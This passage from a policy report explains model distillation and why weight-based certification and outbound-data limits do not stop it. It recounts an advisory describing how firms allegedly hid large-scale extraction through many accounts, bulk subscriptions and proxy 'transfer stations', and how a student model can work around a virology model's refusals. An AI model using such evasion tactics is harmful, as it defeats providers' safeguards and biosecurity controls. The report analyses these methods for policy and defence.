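A competitor can also acquire some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training its own model (the student) on the ordinary answers of the original (the teacher). If those answers include step-by-step reasoning, the student can learn how to approach a problem as well as what to conclude.

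The teacher's weights never leave the certified data center, and the student need not contain any of them. A rule about descendants, as defined above, would therefore not cover the student. Comparing weights wouldn't reveal the connection, and similar answers would be weak evidence of it, since two developers may have trained on much of the same text. The EU guidelines concern modifications of an existing model, so they would presumably treat a student trained from scratch as a separate model with its own computation. The expired US export rule counted some of the teacher's computation too, but it depended on developers knowing and reporting the figure.

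Limits on outgoing data can't prevent distillation either. Ten billion tokens of answers take up about 40 gigabytes, a small fraction of a one-terabyte model. At 63 kilobytes a second, the dividing line in the expired rule's six-month test, they would leave the building in

40 billion bytes ÷ 63,000 bytes a second ≈ 635,000 seconds,

or about a week. A busy chat service sends that much out much faster, and nothing about the traffic looks like theft.

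If the virology model refuses dangerous questions, or a filter blocks its answers, the student can't learn those answers directly. But it may still learn to reason better about science in general. Its developer could then supply the missing knowledge with papers, as in the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, and decide whether to train it to refuse any questions.

### The accusations of September 2026

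The US government considers distillation a major security problem. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. For example, they said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

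According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers so that no single American company saw the whole pattern. Some bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They also used "transfer stations", gray-market services that pass on requests and hide where they come from. All of this broke the American companies' terms of use.

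China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations the next day. A spokesperson called them groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). The spokesperson accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies.

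The ministry is right that distillation is common, and the agencies call it a legitimate research technique. The agencies object to the scale, the violations of usage terms and the disguised accounts. The ministry's general defense of distillation doesn't address those charges.

The agencies also called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development and said it had made building a frontier model much faster and cheaper. The ministry's spokesperson, by contrast, described it as a common way for models to learn from one another.

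Token counts alone don't show how much distillation contributed. Moonshot probably trained Kimi K2.5 on about 30 trillion tokens, so ten billion distilled tokens would be only 0.03% of the total. But the fine-tuning experiments show that a tiny amount of well-chosen data can greatly change a model. To measure the effect, someone would have to train the same model with and without the distilled data, and neither side has published such a comparison.

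The advisory lists the models that each company allegedly copied but gives little evidence that outsiders can check. The agencies date DeepSeek's extraction to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet their list for DeepSeek includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. These problems don't disprove the main accusation, but they are a reason to be cautious about the details.

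If the agencies are right about Kimi K3, distillation also moved some of the abilities of Claude Fable 5, a closed model, through an American company's servers into an open-weight model that anyone can run. A certificate for those servers would have remained valid, because nobody stole Claude Fable 5's weights.

The agencies advise American companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and to share information about suspicious customers. A regulator could require certified hosts to do both. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that the data are less useful. That would be risky for the virology model, because if the host mistook the vaccine institute for a distiller, the institute's researchers could unknowingly receive slightly wrong answers about a virus. For such a model, openly refusing to answer or suspending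 the account would be safer.
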